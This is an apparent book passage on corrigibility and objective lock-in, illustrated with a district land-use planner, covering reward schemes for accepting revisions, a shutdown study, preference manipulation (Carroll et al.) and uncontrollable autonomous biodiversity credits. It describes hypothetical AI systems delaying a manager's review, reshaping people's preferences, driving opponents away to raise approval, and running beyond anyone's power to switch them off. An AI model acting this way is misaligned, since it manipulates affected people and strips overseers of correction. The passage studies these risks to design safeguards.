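Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way around some of these difficulties. The designer gives the system the option to refuse any change to its objective without penalty. The system estimates how well each action would turn out if it refused. It then receives that estimate as an immediate reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts the change.

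Suppose a planner earns 8,000 if it plants normally and refuses the revision, and 7,990 if it delays the manager's review before planting. If it accepts the revision, it receives credit as if it had kept its old objective, plus a bonus of 1. Planting normally and accepting the revision then earns 8,001, the highest reward available, so the planner gains nothing by delaying the review.

Hudson proves that the method produces a corrigible objective without reducing performance before a change arrives, and reports success in gridworlds and in tests with language models. The method needs accurate estimates of each action's value. It also needs every way of blocking a change to carry at least a small penalty, because otherwise the system would be indifferent between blocking the change and allowing it.

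A system that accepted every instruction would also be unsafe, because anyone could replace its objective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which also follows malicious instructions. A reward formula cannot determine who has that authority, so people have to decide this before the system starts work.

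A useful planner must also persist through setbacks. It should replant after a drought kills the seedlings, but not treat a herder's objection as another obstacle to overcome. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes balancing persistence with openness to correction as the underlying engineering problem.

Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to train systems that strike this balance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that no result yet settles the question. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current AI models usually stopped when told to, but none did so in every situation.

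### When people's preferences change

A system can also avoid revision by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his total rating over a long enough period will convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

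The same could happen with land. Suppose the district's residents rate pasture at +2 a year and plantation at −10. If the system turns the pasture into a plantation, people find jobs there and get used to it, and after the first year they rate it at +5. The next table shows the ten-year total under three ways of counting the ratings.

| Whose values count | Keep the pasture | Plant the pasture | Plan chosen |
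|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' values in each year | 20 | 35 | Plant |
| Residents' values at the start | 20 | −100 | Keep |
| Residents' values at the end | 20 | 50 | Plant |

Using the values people held at the start can prevent legitimate changes of mind, even though it looks like the safest choice here. If the district had begun as a plantation that its residents liked, the system would preserve it even after they came to want pasture. It might also try to change their minds back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking people again every few years may not help, because if the system has shaped their views, their answers will reflect its influence.

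Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives. Over three years, keeping the pasture scores 6 and planting it scores 0, so even a system that uses each year's values would keep it. But a system that plans for only one year might send out misleading leaflets that improve this year's ratings and destroy trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. The most cautious definition protects the pasture in the district because it rejects any plan that people would rate worse than inaction under even one set of values they might come to hold.

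The same rule could block a change that many people would welcome. Suppose fishers rate a fishing ban in one bay at −10, then at +5 a year later, when they are catching bigger fish outside it. These ratings are identical to those for the plantation. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematics alone can't show whether an influence is legitimate.

Russell compares the moulding of preferences by machines to propaganda, but the ratings can also improve without anyone changing their mind, because opponents may move away. Suppose 40 of the district's 100 households support a plantation, and 45 of the 60 that oppose it leave after losing their grazing. Support rises from 40 per cent to 73 per cent. A planner that simply maximised approval among current residents would therefore have a reason to drive opponents out.

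As precautions, the manager can record people's views before the project begins, keep asking the families who leave, and have someone other than the planner or its funder run the survey. These steps make the influence visible, but people still have to decide whether to accept it.

### Autonomous biodiversity credits

An objective can also become hard to change because institutions depend on it, even if the system does nothing to defend it. Millard, Barzin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous biodiversity credits on the horizon?*, warn that AI could take this to an extreme. A biodiversity credit is a certificate for an improvement in nature that would not otherwise have happened. They define an autonomous credit as a financial asset for nature that an AI agent and a satellite-based financial model measure remotely, with automatic payment in real time.

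Such credits would combine three technologies. AI agents would gather the data and could register projects. "Spatial finance" would use satellite data to calculate how much a piece of land had improved. Programmable payment would release the money as soon as the result met a condition set in advance.

These credits do not yet exist. In October 2025, Millard and colleagues searched for schemes moving in this direction and listed eight for biodiversity and six for carbon. Two of the biodiversity schemes, MERIT and GainForest, appeared to connect remote monitoring to programmable payment. Six others seemed close to having one of those two technologies, and the remaining six did not seem close to having either. None used AI agents to gather data.

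Millard and colleagues worry about a scenario in which a law requires companies to buy credits and the price of credits rises. Landowners then earn more from restoring forest than from growing food, so they take farmland out of production and food prices go up. By then, the software may be running on computers in many countries, with nobody able to switch it off. In the worst case, the only way to stop the payments might be to withdraw the public satellite data the system relies on, which would also cut off everyone else who uses the data.

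Millard and colleagues acknowledge that some natural factors could slow the system's effects, though none guarantees that it would remain under control. Forests grow slowly, which may keep credit prices from swinging quickly. As food becomes scarcer, farming becomes more profitable and some owners should return to it. Land sales are also slow and subject to different laws in each country, although an owner can change how a field is used without selling it.

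One proposal is for developers to keep the power to cancel a credit's monetary value, and for a person to take part in at least one stage, such as registration or sale. Regulators would also rule out unwanted results, such as large uniform plantations. Requiring a person's involvement would slow the market and create a point for legal intervention.

The technology is the most plausible part of the scenario, and Millard and colleagues themselves consider the politics and economics more speculative. If companies buy credits because the law requires them to, the government can stop accepting those credits. The software might keep issuing them, but most buyers would stop buying. A government could also forbid converting farmland, whatever the software was paying.

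Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, says that credits companies buy to meet legal duties need additional monitoring and oversight. A regulator that insisted on this oversight would probably reject a scheme with no people in it. Speculators could keep the price of credits high even if no law required companies to buy them, as they do with cryptocurrencies, but they would have to spend enormous sums to affect a country's food supply.

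A smaller failure is easier to imagine and doesn't require an AI agent. A charity could fund an ordinary payment program that pays for any new forest visible from space, and publish the program in a form that nobody can edit. If the program's map labels ancient savanna as degraded forest, landowners could earn money by planting trees there until the fund runs out.

### Contracts that depend on the old target

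Ordinary contracts can also discourage people from revising the objective. Suppose the district's manager has promised a funder 8,000 tonnes of carbon a year for 30 years and must pay $50 for every missing tonne. Reserving land for the herders would leave the district 1,300 tonnes short each year, at a cost of $65,000. The manager could change the software's objective immediately, but may decide against it because of the penalty.

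Other people also come to depend on the target. A bank may have lent money against the expected payments, and a sawmill may have hired workers to process the timber. They have good reasons to oppose a revision, even if they never wanted the herders to lose their pasture.

Carbon credits make this conflict especially hard because buyers need the carbon to stay in the soil or trees. Once a factory has used a credit to cover its emissions, clearing the trees to restore pasture releases carbon that the factory has already counted as stored. Someone would then have to pay for equal storage elsewhere.

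A contract can leave room for revision by naming the harms that allow the parties to reopen it, such as a dry stream or the loss of customary grazing. It can also say in advance who pays if they do. Investors will offer less money or ask for a higher return if they expect that a review could end the contract. A 2 per cent chance of this each year, for example, amounts to about a 45 per cent chance over 30 years.

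The amount of compensation matters for the same reason as in the shutdown problem. A landowner who receives too little when a project stops has a reason to hide the dry stream. One who receives a normal year's income may prefer the project to stop during a drought, when the trees would have earned less. Basing the payment on what similar land earned that year would reduce that preference, provided the landowner can't influence the comparison.
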